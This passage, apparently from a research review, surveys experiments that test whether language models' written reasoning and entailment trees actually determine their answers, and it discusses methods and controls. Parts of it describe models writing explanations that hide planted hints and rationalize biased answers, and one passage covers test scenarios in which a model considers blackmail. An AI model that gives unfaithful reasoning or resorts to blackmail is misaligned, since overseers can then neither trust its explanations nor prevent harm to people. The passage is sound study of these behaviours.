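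- **Adding mistakes** replaces one sentence with a mistaken version written by another model. The original model then writes the rest.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the beginning of the reasoning, and the model again writes the rest.
- **Filler tokens** replace all the reasoning with a row of dots.

Cutting the reasoning short (early answering) and adding mistakes to it both test for post-hoc reasoning. Paraphrasing tests whether the model encodes useful information in its choice of words. Filler tokens, like the dots that Wei and colleagues tried, test whether extra computation alone helps.

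In one question, 30% of an imaginary people, the Huhulians, own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of all Huhulians have at least four TVs. When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%. But 6% wasn't one of the options, and the model chose 4.67%. The answer clearly depended on the edited step, although it didn't match what that step implied. A researcher who counts only answers that exactly match the edited reasoning would miss cases like this.

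Lanham and colleagues measured how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where they cut or edited the reasoning. Scores range from 0 (the answer never changed) to 1 (it always did).

| Questions | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
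| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model relied on its reasoning least for school science questions, the kind in EntailmentBank. On the three sets of science questions, giving the full reasoning instead of none changed fewer than 10% of the answers, compared with more than 60% for algebra, probably because the model could already answer most of the science questions correctly without reasoning.

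The gain in accuracy from reasoning is a poor measure of how much the answers depend on it. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on it more than on any other dataset except the algebra one. The reasoning must have corrected some wrong answers and made about as many right answers wrong.

Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost the same, and filler tokens didn't improve it, so neither information hidden in the wording nor extra computation seems to explain why reasoning helped this model. At least 80% of the added mistakes were plausible. The others may not have been real mistakes, in which case the scores slightly understate how much the model relied on its reasoning.

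Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter one did. On addition problems, where they could control the difficulty, answers depended less on the reasoning as models became larger or problems easier.

### Later models

Later experiments also found large differences between tasks. When Bao and colleagues replaced the numbers in GPT-3.5's reasoning with random ones, its accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 74% to 2%, but on sums of six- and nine-digit numbers it fell only from 78% to 76%. The model apparently didn't need the digit-by-digit steps it wrote out for the long additions.

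Training may also affect how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) found that reasoning had a stronger effect on the answers of models trained only to follow instructions than on those of models also trained with human feedback, such as ChatGPT. Because it compared different models, differences other than training could explain the result.

Resck and colleagues tested whether models rely more on their reasoning when they can't recall the answer. They gave four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters the same exam questions in eight languages, expecting a model to know less in languages with less training text. In one test, they replaced a single word of the reasoning with its opposite. On knowledge questions, this affected the model's confidence in 4% of its English answers and 35% of its Yoruba answers. On questions that need calculation or logic,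 reliance on the reasoning did not increase in this way in languages with less training text.

Some of the difference could come from which answers Resck and colleagues were able to use, since 97% of the English responses were valid but only 35% of the Yoruba ones. But the pattern also appeared among questions with valid answers in both languages, where the edit changed only the Yoruba answer in 80 cases and only the English answer in 9. For calculation and logic questions, the figures were 73 and 40. An entailment tree is therefore more likely to have no effect on the answer when it concerns a familiar fact than when it concerns an obscure one, even if the same model wrote both trees.

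Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, reversed the first step of GPT-4o's reasoning and had the model write the rest again. The answer stayed essentially the same in 77% of 30 cases, with reported rates of 96% for science, 92% for general knowledge and 20% for maths. The order is plausible, but the figures are unreliable because no division of 30 cases among the subjects could produce both 96% and 92%. Khanzadeh also found that the model often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original conclusion. In those cases, the new reasoning may have produced the unchanged answer.

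A model that can answer without reasoning may still follow a complete wrong argument. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answered 99% of a set of problems correctly with no written reasoning. The researchers found ten problems that it could solve this way but had got wrong when it reasoned in writing. When they gave the model its complete wrong reasoning again, it repeated the wrong answer on all ten. The sample is tiny, and the reasoning may have ended with the wrong result, which the model could have copied. Still, the results suggest that one altered step and a wholly different argument can have very different effects on the same model.

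There is less evidence about the strongest current models. As Somov and colleagues point out, these tests require control over the text of a model's reasoning, which most closed models don't allow.

### Structures that determine the answer

With free-form reasoning, it is often unclear what the answer should be after an edit. Somov and colleagues avoid this problem in *Breaking the Chain* by choosing tasks in which a known function C turns an intermediate structure into an answer. They used four benchmarks:

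- In RiceChem, the model grades a student's chemistry answer. It marks each item on a checklist true or false, and the grade is the number of true items.
- In AVeriTeC, it checks a factual claim by answering up to seven yes-or-no questions, which determine the verdict.
- In TabFact, it checks a statement against a table by writing a formal query. The result of the query is the answer.
- In CRUXEval, it predicts the output of a short Python function by writing a trace of the variables at each line.

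For example, one function adds 1 to its input x, stores the result as y and returns twice y. Given an input of 3, the model correctly writes y = 4 and answers 8. The researchers then change the trace to y = 7 and leave the function and input unchanged. A model that uses the trace should now answer 14, while one that runs the function itself will still answer 8.

The two main scores are:

F_ID = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ]

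F_strong = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ and C(mᵢ*) = yᵢ*]

For question i, mᵢ is the structure the model wrote and yᵢ is its answer. The edited structure is mᵢ*, and yᵢ* is the answer the model gives after seeing it. 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of questions. F_ID is the share of questions where the answer matches the model's own structure (ID stands for "in-distribution", meaning the structure is unedited). F_strong is the share where the answer matches the structure both before and after the edit. The difference between them is the share where the answer matched the original structure but not the edited one.

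Neither score depends on whether the original answer was correct. If the model had written y = 5 in the example and answered 10, it would still count towards F_ID.

Somov and colleagues tested 12 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The table gives average percentages across all 12, calculated from the paper's results for each model. The last column, F_strong divided by F_ID, is the share of initially consistent answers that followed the edit.

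| Benchmark | F_ID | F_strong | Gap (points) | Consistent answers that followed the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63 | 46 | 18 | 72 |
| AVeriTeC | 70 | 46 | 24 | 65 |
| TabFact | 29 | 22 | 7 | 75 |
| CRUXEval | 46 | 23 | 24 | 49 |

The paper gives average gaps of about 18 to 23 points for RiceChem, AVeriTeC and CRUXEval, though these figures seem to leave out the largest model, Qwen3-235B. TabFact's gap is small, but most answers there didn't match the model's own query even before the edit, so the small gap doesn't show that models generally rely more on the structure.

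The structures clearly had some influence, because otherwise almost no answers would have followed the edits. But between a quarter and a half of the answers that initially agreed with their structures did not follow the edits, so checking only for that initial agreement would overstate how much the models relied on the structures.

Larger models followed edits more often on some tasks and less often on others, as four models from the Qwen 3 family show:

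| Parameters (billions) | RiceChem F_ID | RiceChem F_strong | CRUXEval F_ID | CRUXEval F_strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 44 | 17 | 26 | 13 |
| 8 | 63 | 52 | 55 | 30 |
| 32 | 85 | 75 | 66 | 24 |
| 235 | 83 | 70 | 74 | 16 |

On code, the largest model's answers matched its own traces 74% of the time, but only 16% matched both before and after the edit. Somov and colleagues suggest that models that are better at code can work out the output directly from the function, so they need the trace less. In RiceChem, a model can't easily predict the grade without counting the checklist items, and larger models count them more accurately.

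The AVeriTeC results also fit this explanation. The models averaged about 82% accuracy without a checklist and 59% with one, so having to write the checklist apparently made them less accurate.

### Corrupting and correcting a structure

Somov and colleagues corrupted the model's structure when it was right, as in the code example, and corrected it when it was wrong. In one RiceChem case, the model marked four checklist items as true but gave a grade of 6. The correct checklist had only two true items, and when the researchers supplied it, the model changed the grade to 2.

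Most models followed corruptions more often than corrections, especially on RiceChem and TabFact. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix a model's answer by fixing its tree. However, the researchers corrected only structures that the model had got wrong, and those questions were probably harder, which could explain some of the difference.

The paper reports no control edits, so we don't know how often the models would have changed their answers after a harmless rewording. This matters less because a change counts only if the model gives the answer implied by the edited structure. An edit that merely disrupts the model is unlikely to produce 14 by chance, but it could easily produce "refuted" when there are only two verdicts.

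### Attempts to make models follow the edits

A model might ignore an edit because it treats the conflict with the source as a mistake. Somov and colleagues told models that someone might have altered the structure and that they should trust it over the source. In a stronger version of this instruction, they called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH".

The strongest instructions had inconsistent effects. With them, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's F_strong rose from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but fell from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC, while a Llama model of the same size fell from 27% to 17% on RiceChem and rose from 26% to 35% on AVeriTeC. Somov and colleagues describe the improvements as limited, but some larger models improved a lot on AVeriTeC, with Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model rising from 50% to 76% and Llama's 70-billion-parameter model from 59% to 75%. At least some of the models' departures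 from the checklist seem to have been reasonable responses to contradictory text.

They also gave eight models an external tool that calculates C. For instance, the model passes its checklist to a program that counts the true items, rather than writing a grade itself. The gap between F_ID and F_strong fell below 3 points in most cases, although two small models still had gaps of 26 and 18 points on RiceChem.

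Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap arose because the model had trouble calculating the answer, not because it bypassed the structure. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the tool both does the calculation and prevents the model from substituting its own answer. For code traces, they favour the bypass explanation.

Using the tool also made answers less accurate on three of the four benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC, from 49% to 28% on TabFact and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval. Badly formed calls to the tool may explain some of the drop, but we would also expect a drop if the models had often written a wrong structure and then reached the right answer without using it.

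Somov and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models to prefer responses that followed an edited structure over responses that kept the original answer. This training raised the Qwen model's F_strong from 52% to 73% on RiceChem and from 30% to 37% on CRUXEval. On AVeriTeC, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its F_ID from 72% to 93%, both of which are measured without edits. Its F_strong there fell from 31% to 29%, so it was no more likely to follow an edited checklist than before.

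### Proof graphs

The test most similar to one on entailment trees uses proofs for ProofWriter questions. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to write their reasoning as a graph that a program can execute. For an arithmetic problem, the nodes are numbers and operations. For a ProofWriter question, they form a proof, and the last node gives true or false. In the faithfulness experiments, the model also writes its own answer after the graph, so the researchers can compare that answer with the program's result.

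They compared models given only two examples in the prompt, models with supervised training on correct graphs, and models with that training followed by reinforcement learning. They edited the graphs by replacing nodes or operations and calculated F_strong as Somov and colleagues did. The table gives percentages averaged over the four models.

| Training | ProofWriter | iGSM (generated arithmetic problems) | MATH (competition problems) | GSM8K with altered arithmetic |
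|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt only | 28.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Supervised training | 49.4 | 44.0 | 21.4 | 0 |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 52.4 | 48.2 | 40.2 | 0 |

On ProofWriter, reinforcement learning added only 3 points, which is small compared with the spread of 22 to 25 points among models around each average. Even after all the training, nearly half of the answers failed to match the graph either before or after the edit. Some of the successes could also be due to chance, since a model that answered at random after an edit would match a true-or-false graph half the time.

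The reinforcement learning gave a model 3 points when its written answer matched the result of its graph, whether or not the answer was correct, and took away half a point when they differed. On ProofWriter, the average difference between the accuracy of the written answers and that of the graphs fell from 11.8 percentage points to 3.5. Senatorov and colleagues note that a small difference is necessary but not sufficient for the answer to come from the graph. By then, each model was getting at least 93% of its answers and 90% of its graph results right, so, as with PRover, the two would usually have agreed even if the answers did not come from the graphs.

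Senatorov and colleagues conclude that changed answers indicate "genuine reliance on the generated structure". The ProofWriter results support only the weaker conclusion that the models relied on their proofs some of the time.

The zeros in the last column come from word problems in which the researchers redefined the arithmetic symbols. In one problem, a + b might mean a + b − 2. The prompt includes the new definitions, and the correct graph has the same shape as before but a different result. After reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote graphs that gave the right result for 44.3% of the problems. Its written answers were right for only 0.2%, but 42.0% of them matched the answers to the original problems.

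Senatorov and colleagues infer that the model had memorized those answers, and they found signs that GSM8K had been in its training data. But a model would get the same numbers if it read its own graph and did ordinary arithmetic, relying on the graph but ignoring the new definitions. F_strong would be zero in either case. The researchers could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the answers after an edit match the edited graph under ordinary arithmetic, since memorized answers would stay the same.

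### Open-domain entailment trees

Senatorov and colleagues also trained their models to write EntailmentBank trees, but they couldn't calculate F_ID or F_strong for these trees because the answer is part of the input and the model doesn't give one. The standard scores, which *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022) summarizes, compare the leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions with those of the annotators' tree, so they don't measure whether an answer changes.

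Dalvi and colleagues found an error in one of their model's trees. From premises about a person in a dark room and another looking in, the model concluded that "the person outside can see the person in the dark room", which contradicted the answer the tree was meant to support. The researchers had supplied that answer, so the contradiction could not change it.

No one appears to have published an editing test on open-domain entailment trees. A researcher could run one by giving a model a multiple-choice science question without marking the correct option and having it write a tree before it chooses. Removing the root might not hide the model's choice, because an intermediate conclusion may already state the full hypothesis, as in one tree that Dalvi and colleagues found.

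The researcher would also have trouble telling which option an edited tree supports. If "humans breathe oxygen" were changed to "humans breathe nitrogen" in a tree about astronauts' backpacks, no known function would give the new answer, so people would have to judge. The researcher could avoid this by replacing the whole tree with one written for a wrong option. Such trees are easy to get, since *Entailer*'s early generator produced one for every wrong option it tried. If the model then chose the wrong option, and a reworded version of its own tree left its choice unchanged, this would be good evidence that it used the tree. If it kept its original choice, it might have ignored the tree or rejected a false premise in it.

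## Reading the result: why a changed or unchanged answer can mislead

If a researcher edits an entailment tree and the answer changes, the change may have nothing to do with the tree's argument. If the answer stays the same, it may still have come from the tree. Either result can mislead for several reasons, and the researcher can check for most of them by adding another edit or choosing different questions.

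### Changed answers: copying the conclusion

If a researcher changes only the root of the Charlie tree to "Charlie is not quiet" and the model answers "false", the model may have just copied the root, so we can't tell whether it used the premises.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured this problem with questions from GSM8K, whose worked solutions end with a line like "The answer is 24". Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, each question with its solution, either intact or with the first, middle or last third of the steps corrupted, for example by turning a plus into a minus. The model was right 97% of the time with intact solutions. Corrupting the first or middle third made almost no difference, but corrupting the last third lowered accuracy to 21%.

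Most of the apparent effect of corrupting the last calculations came from the answer line. When Garcia removed that line and kept the reasoning, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76.

Garcia also combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong answer lines. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
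|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Right | 95 | 99 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 5 |

Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning. It does matter more, but when the answer line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy by 38 points for one model and 31 for the other. The first two rows alone would suggest that the reasoning had almost no effect, so a correct answer line can hide the influence of the steps above it. Leaving the root in an edited tree can therefore also make an unchanged answer misleading.

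The answer's position also matters. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of correct reasoning, but 2% of the time when it came before the question. The root is therefore a particular problem in trees that run from the leaves upward, such as EntailmentBank's, because it comes last. Larger models in the same family followed the wrong final line less often, 6% of the time with 14 billion parameters and 1% with 32 billion. Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters, followed it 30% of the time. Garcia did not test the largest models.

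A model that copies the last line of a finished text may still have needed the earlier steps to write that line. When Garcia stopped two Qwen models after the first step of their own reasoning, they could correctly answer fewer than 5% of the questions they later got right.

The control is to remove the root, along with any intermediate conclusion that states the answer, and then measure accuracy again before making other edits, because the removal can itself lower accuracy. When Garcia replaced the answer line with a neutral sentence and left all the reasoning intact, Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 61% to 27%.

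### Changed answers: reacting to strange or contradictory text

An edit can also change the answer by confusing the model. In one version of the experiment, Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then gave its answer with the wrong sign on 94 of 100 problems.

On a true-or-false question, a model might answer "false" after its tree is edited either because it followed the edited tree or because the edit contradicted the source and lowered the model's confidence in the whole claim.

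An edit that should lead to one specific new answer helps separate these explanations. The researcher could ask whether Charlie is quiet, rough, round or cold, and change the last rule in the tree so that big young people are rough instead of quiet. A model that follows the edited tree should answer "rough". If the edit only confuses the model, and it chooses at random among the other three words, "rough" should make up about a third of its changed answers.

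Another control is to add an irrelevant contradiction. ProofWriter's original list of facts includes "Erin is young", so the researcher could add "Erin is not young" to Charlie's tree. This contradicts the source but does not affect whether Charlie is quiet. If it changes the answer about as often as the edit to Charlie's own facts, the model is probably reacting to contradictions in general.

### Unchanged answers: repairing the edit

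Many models notice and correct mistakes in their reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this on nine open models trained to reason at length before answering. They used 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models could solve. They interrupted each model's correct reasoning at five points, made one of seven kinds of edit, and had the model continue eight times. Some edits added a wrong step or a made-up fact, and others added random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia.

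Most of the models nearly always recovered, usually reaching the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. In one problem, the models had to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is placed in front of it. After the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, a model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the correct equation.

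Von Recum and colleagues think that such expressions of doubt are central to recovery. Doubt increased after most edits. On the logic problems, adding the word "Wait" improved recovery by up to 21 percentage points after unrelated reasoning, but by only about 1 point after a wrong step or a made-up fact. The models already recovered from most of those mistakes, so there was little room for improvement.

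Suppose a researcher changes "Charlie is kind" to "Charlie is not kind" and has the model write the rest of the tree. The model might reverse the edit by writing that Charlie is blue and blue people are kind, then reach the original answer, "quiet". That answer might have come from the corrected tree, so it would not be evidence of rationalization.

The researcher can detect a repair by reading what the model writes after the edit. A longer continuation may also indicate a repair. In seven of the nine models, a made-up fact lengthened the reasoning by 11% to 21%. To prevent a repair, the researcher can turn off private reasoning and ask for the answer immediately after the edited tree.

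A deleted step can also reappear later in the reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which a model decides whether to blackmail someone. When they removed a sentence from the model's reasoning, the same idea often reappeared later. They therefore kept removing it and generating new continuations until it no longer reappeared, and only then measured the effect on the decision. For the Charlie tree, this would mean deleting "Charlie is young" and counting only continuations that never restate it. Those continuations might differ in other ways too, so the comparison isn't perfect.

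A model may also ignore an edit that doesn't resemble its own writing. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns. Those written by hand or taken from another model had little effect on the final decision, while those the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Researchers could likewise sample many versions of a tree's step and keep one with the meaning they need. This may be impossible for a plainly false step, because the model might never generate "Charlie is not young".

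In von Recum and colleagues' experiments, a paraphrase meant to be harmless lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. It removed many of the expressions of doubt, and most models then continued in the same confident style and wrote much less. A paraphrase can therefore change an answer even when it preserves the argument. If a researcher uses a paraphrase as the control, a real effect of the argument may look like a reaction to rewording.

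### Unchanged answers: a second proof

An outcome is causally overdetermined if it has two causes and either would have been enough. When two people push a door that each could have opened alone, it still opens if one of them stops pushing. We would be wrong to conclude from this that the person's push had contributed nothing.

A second proof can do the same for an answer. Suppose the source also states that Charlie is cold and that cold people are quiet, and the model writes both proofs. The table shows what happens if the model uses both proofs and the researcher's edits break one or both.

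| Proof through "young" | Proof through "cold" | Is Charlie quiet? |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | True |
| Broken | Intact | True |
| Intact | Broken | True |
| Broken | Broken | False |

Editing the proofs one at a time would suggest that neither matters, so the control is to edit both. Editing only the proof through "young" would also miss the original answer's dependence on it if the model first used only that proof and switched to the other after the edit.

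Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a score for free-form reasoning that partly allows for overdetermination. They slightly alter the numbers in a step, in the steps before it, or in both, and ask for an answer immediately after the step. If P is the probability of the model's original answer, then:

necessity = P(step intact, earlier steps intact) − P(step altered, earlier steps intact)

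sufficiency = P(step intact, earlier steps altered) − P(step altered, earlier steps altered)

score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2

Suppose we treat the proof through "cold" as the earlier steps and the proof through "young" as the step being tested. Breaking only the "young" proof doesn't change the answer, so its necessity is 0. But if the "cold" proof is already broken, the answer depends entirely on the "young" proof, so its sufficiency is 1. Its score is 0.5, whereas with a single edit it would have seemed to have no influence.

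On competition maths problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B still scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call these steps "decorative", but a step may score low because it only matters later. "Charlie is kind" might have little effect on an answer given immediately, even if the model needs it to infer that Charlie is young. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from one model's reasoning, its accuracy stayed much the same, which is better evidence that many steps were unnecessary.

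The model may also work out a second proof without writing it down. This is harder to rule out because no edit to the tree can change the unwritten proof. Detecting it may require activation patching, which changes the model's internal activity instead of its text.

### Unchanged answers: facts outside the tree

Even if there is only one proof, a model that still has access to the source facts may work through them after an edit to "Charlie is young" and answer "true". That answer doesn't show how the model reached its original one.

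The control hides the facts and rules after the model has written the tree, leaving only the question and the edited tree. If the answer changes to "false", the model can follow the tree, and it was probably using the facts and rules when they were visible and its answer stayed the same. However, the model may rely on the tree in the control only because it has nothing else to use.

A researcher can't hide what the model learned in training, which is a problem for entailment trees about science. If a tree says humans breathe nitrogen, the model can still draw on what it learned about their need for oxygen. One solution is to use invented facts, and another is to choose problems the model can't solve without writing out the steps. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) selected three tasks, including counting the business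 days between two dates, on which a small model was right less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it.

Garcia recommends a similar check before any study of which steps matter, which is to run the model on the question alone. If the model does about as well without the steps, an unchanged answer is weak evidence about whether they matter. Many RuleTaker puzzles would fail this check, since the original model didn't need a proof to answer them. Harder questions make the test more informative, but the result may not apply to easy ones.

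### A faithfulness score that partly measures accuracy

A quicker test is to ask each question twice, with and without written reasoning, and count how often the answers match. Lanham and colleagues used this score to compare models of different sizes, treating more matches as a sign of less faithful reasoning.

Accurate models will get a bad score on this test whatever their reasoning does. Let U be the share of matching answers, p the model's accuracy without reasoning and q its accuracy with reasoning. Two correct answers to a multiple-choice question always match, so:

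U ≥ p + q − 1

Lanham and colleagues' model got 96% of the easier school science questions right with reasoning and 96% right without it, so at least 92% of its answers had to be the same in both conditions.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tested the score on three families of open models. Some weak models also had many matching answers because they tended to choose the same letter regardless of the question. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the options, calculated N, the share of questions on which the model still chose the same letter, and divided the score, U, by N. Accuracy explained only 2.5% of the variation in the original score, but 74% in the corrected score.

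Bentham and colleagues conclude that the rate of changed answers is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, but their correction probably created some of the correlation. A model that always chooses "A" has U = 1 and N = 1, so its corrected score is 1. A model that is always right also has U = 1. With four options, shuffling leaves the correct answer under the same letter only a quarter of the time, so N = 0.25 and the corrected score is 4. The correction therefore makes accurate models look less faithful. The original score is still a poor measure, because p and q set a minimum.

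Bentham and colleagues also suggest that a capable model's parameters may contain the knowledge expressed in its reasoning steps. The model could then use the same argument whether or not it writes the steps out, so getting the same answer either way would not mean the tree is inaccurate.

### Testing the tests on known cases

If researchers know why a model gives an answer, they can check whether a faithfulness test detects the reason. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by changing what models treat as true. One version of a model might treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another London. Both should say that Paris is not the capital, but for different reasons. For the Berlin model, a good test should score an explanation that cites Berlin as more faithful than one that cites London.

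The researchers measured how often each test ranked the right explanation higher. Random guessing would score 0.5. The table shows the results for four of Lanham and colleagues' tests, with Qwen 2.5-7B first and Gemma 2-9B second.

| Test | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
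| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |

None of the tests was reliably better than guessing, even when they measured changes in the answer's probability. Versions that recorded only whether the answer changed did much worse. On Qwen, the yes-or-no version of the adding-mistakes test scored between 0.07 and 0.15, probably because it often produced the same result for both explanations, which counts as a failure. Researchers who edit trees should therefore record probabilities when they can.

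Editing tests measure whether the answer depends on the written explanation, while Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the explanation matched the model's altered knowledge. A model's answer could depend on an explanation that doesn't match its knowledge, so the results don't show that editing tests are useless. The models' reasons also weren't always certain, because a check in the analogy task suggested that many of the changes to their knowledge had failed.

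Liu and colleagues had more success with a different kind of known case. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write reasoning for answers that they had already given it in the prompt. Their necessity score compares the probability of the answer with reasoning (p₁) and without it (p₀):

necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) / −(log p₁ + log p₀)

The score is about 0.91 if removing the reasoning lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, and 0 if the probability stays at 0.9. As training progressed, this score distinguished the rationalizing model from an ordinary one on all three tasks. But this was an easy case, because the prompt still contained the correct answer when the researchers removed the reasoning. The score might not detect a model that chooses its own answer and then rationalizes it.

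*FaithCoT-Bench* compared eleven detection methods with the judgments of two experts who read the reasoning. Language models acting as judges generally agreed with the experts most, and tests that edited the reasoning agreed less. The paper explains that editing tests work only when they alter a step that matters to the answer. The comparison also favours judges that read the text, as the experts did. The experts could not observe what caused the answers, so their labels are weaker evidence than a cause researchers have built into the model.

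### From results to conclusions

The table applies when the model writes the tree before the answer and the researcher has repeated each test often enough to rule out chance.

| Result of the edit | Result of the control | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | It stays the same when the researcher removes the root and repeats the edit | The model probably copied the root, so the change is not evidence that it used the premises |
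| Answer changes | It changes about as often after a harmless or irrelevant edit | The model is sensitive to altered text, and the test doesn't show that it used the argument |
| Answer changes to the one the edit predicts, with the root removed | It rarely changes after harmless or irrelevant edits | The answer depends on the edited step, but there may also be a bypass |
| Answer stays the same | The model corrects the edit in later steps | Nothing yet, and the researcher should repeat the test without letting the model write more steps |
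| Answer stays the same | It changes when the researcher also edits a second proof | Either proof is enough for the answer, so the first may have contributed |
| Answer stays the same | It changes when the researcher hides the source facts | The model can follow the tree, but doesn't need this step when it can see the source |
| Answer stays the same | The model gives the same answer without a tree | The model doesn't need to write the tree, but may have used it or the same argument |
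| Answer stays the same, with the root removed and no repair | The model can't answer without a tree, and the researcher finds no second proof | The answer probably doesn't depend on the edited step, but may depend on other steps |

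## Looking for an answer settled before the tree is written

Editing a tree can show that the answer depends on it, but not why the model wrote that tree. A model might settle on "quiet" while reading the question, build a tree to support that answer, and then take its final answer from the tree. Editing the tree would change the final answer, but the tree would still be a rationalization. The causal chain would be Q → E → T → A, where E is the early answer, which exists only inside the model.

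Researchers have two ways to test whether a model chose its answer before writing its explanation. They plant a reason to favour one answer and see what happens to the explanation, or they examine the model's internal activity. Nearly all of this work uses free-form chain of thought. One experiment uses logical proofs and another uses chains of lookups, but none uses open-domain entailment trees.

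### Planted hints

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) worded prompts to push models towards particular answers. The models wrote explanations for the biased answers without mentioning the source of the bias. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave planted hints to models trained to reason at length. Those models acknowledged using the hints less than 20% of the time.

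To run this test on the Charlie puzzle, a researcher could add the line "A Stanford professor thinks Charlie is not quiet". If the model's answer changes from "true" to "false", the researcher checks whether its explanation mentions the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small models, using school science and general knowledge questions. The hints cited a professor, put the answer in the prompt's metadata, or marked an option with black squares. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the explanations failed to mention it. The exact rates are uncertain because the language model that judged the explanations recognized only 31% of those that mentioned the hint.

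The test doesn't transfer well to entailment trees. A tree contains premises and conclusions about its subject, so a professor's opinion has no natural place in it, and most trees would fail the test however they were produced. Looking at how the tree changes is more useful. "Charlie is quiet" follows from the facts and rules, so a tree for the opposite answer would have to contain a false premise or a step that doesn't follow.

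### Whether an unmentioned hint makes the reasoning idle

Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation can omit a cause and still describe steps that mattered. The professor's remark might lead a model to consider different evidence, and that evidence might then lead it to the hinted answer. An explanation that mentioned only the evidence would be incomplete, but it would still describe steps that led to the answer.

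They tested this by replacing all the reasoning with three dots in explanations that didn't mention the hint. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one.

They also separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the reasoning. Let x be the question and x′ the same question with the hint. Let c be the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, and c′ the reasoning it wrote with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

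direct effect = average of p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer normally has a probability of 0.1. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 0.3, so the direct effect is 0.2. Leaving out the hint but supplying the reasoning written with it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, so the indirect effect is 0.4.

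With the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three models on all three sets of questions. It was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. With the metadata hint, which gives the answer away, the direct effect was usually larger.

These results are good evidence that reasoning can affect the answer even when it omits a hint, but they don't rule out rationalization. A model could choose the professor's answer first and then write an argument for it. That argument would still raise the probability of the answer when the model was given the argument without the hint, which is the chain Q → E → T → A again. If the reasoning stated its conclusion, the model could also have copied the answer from it.

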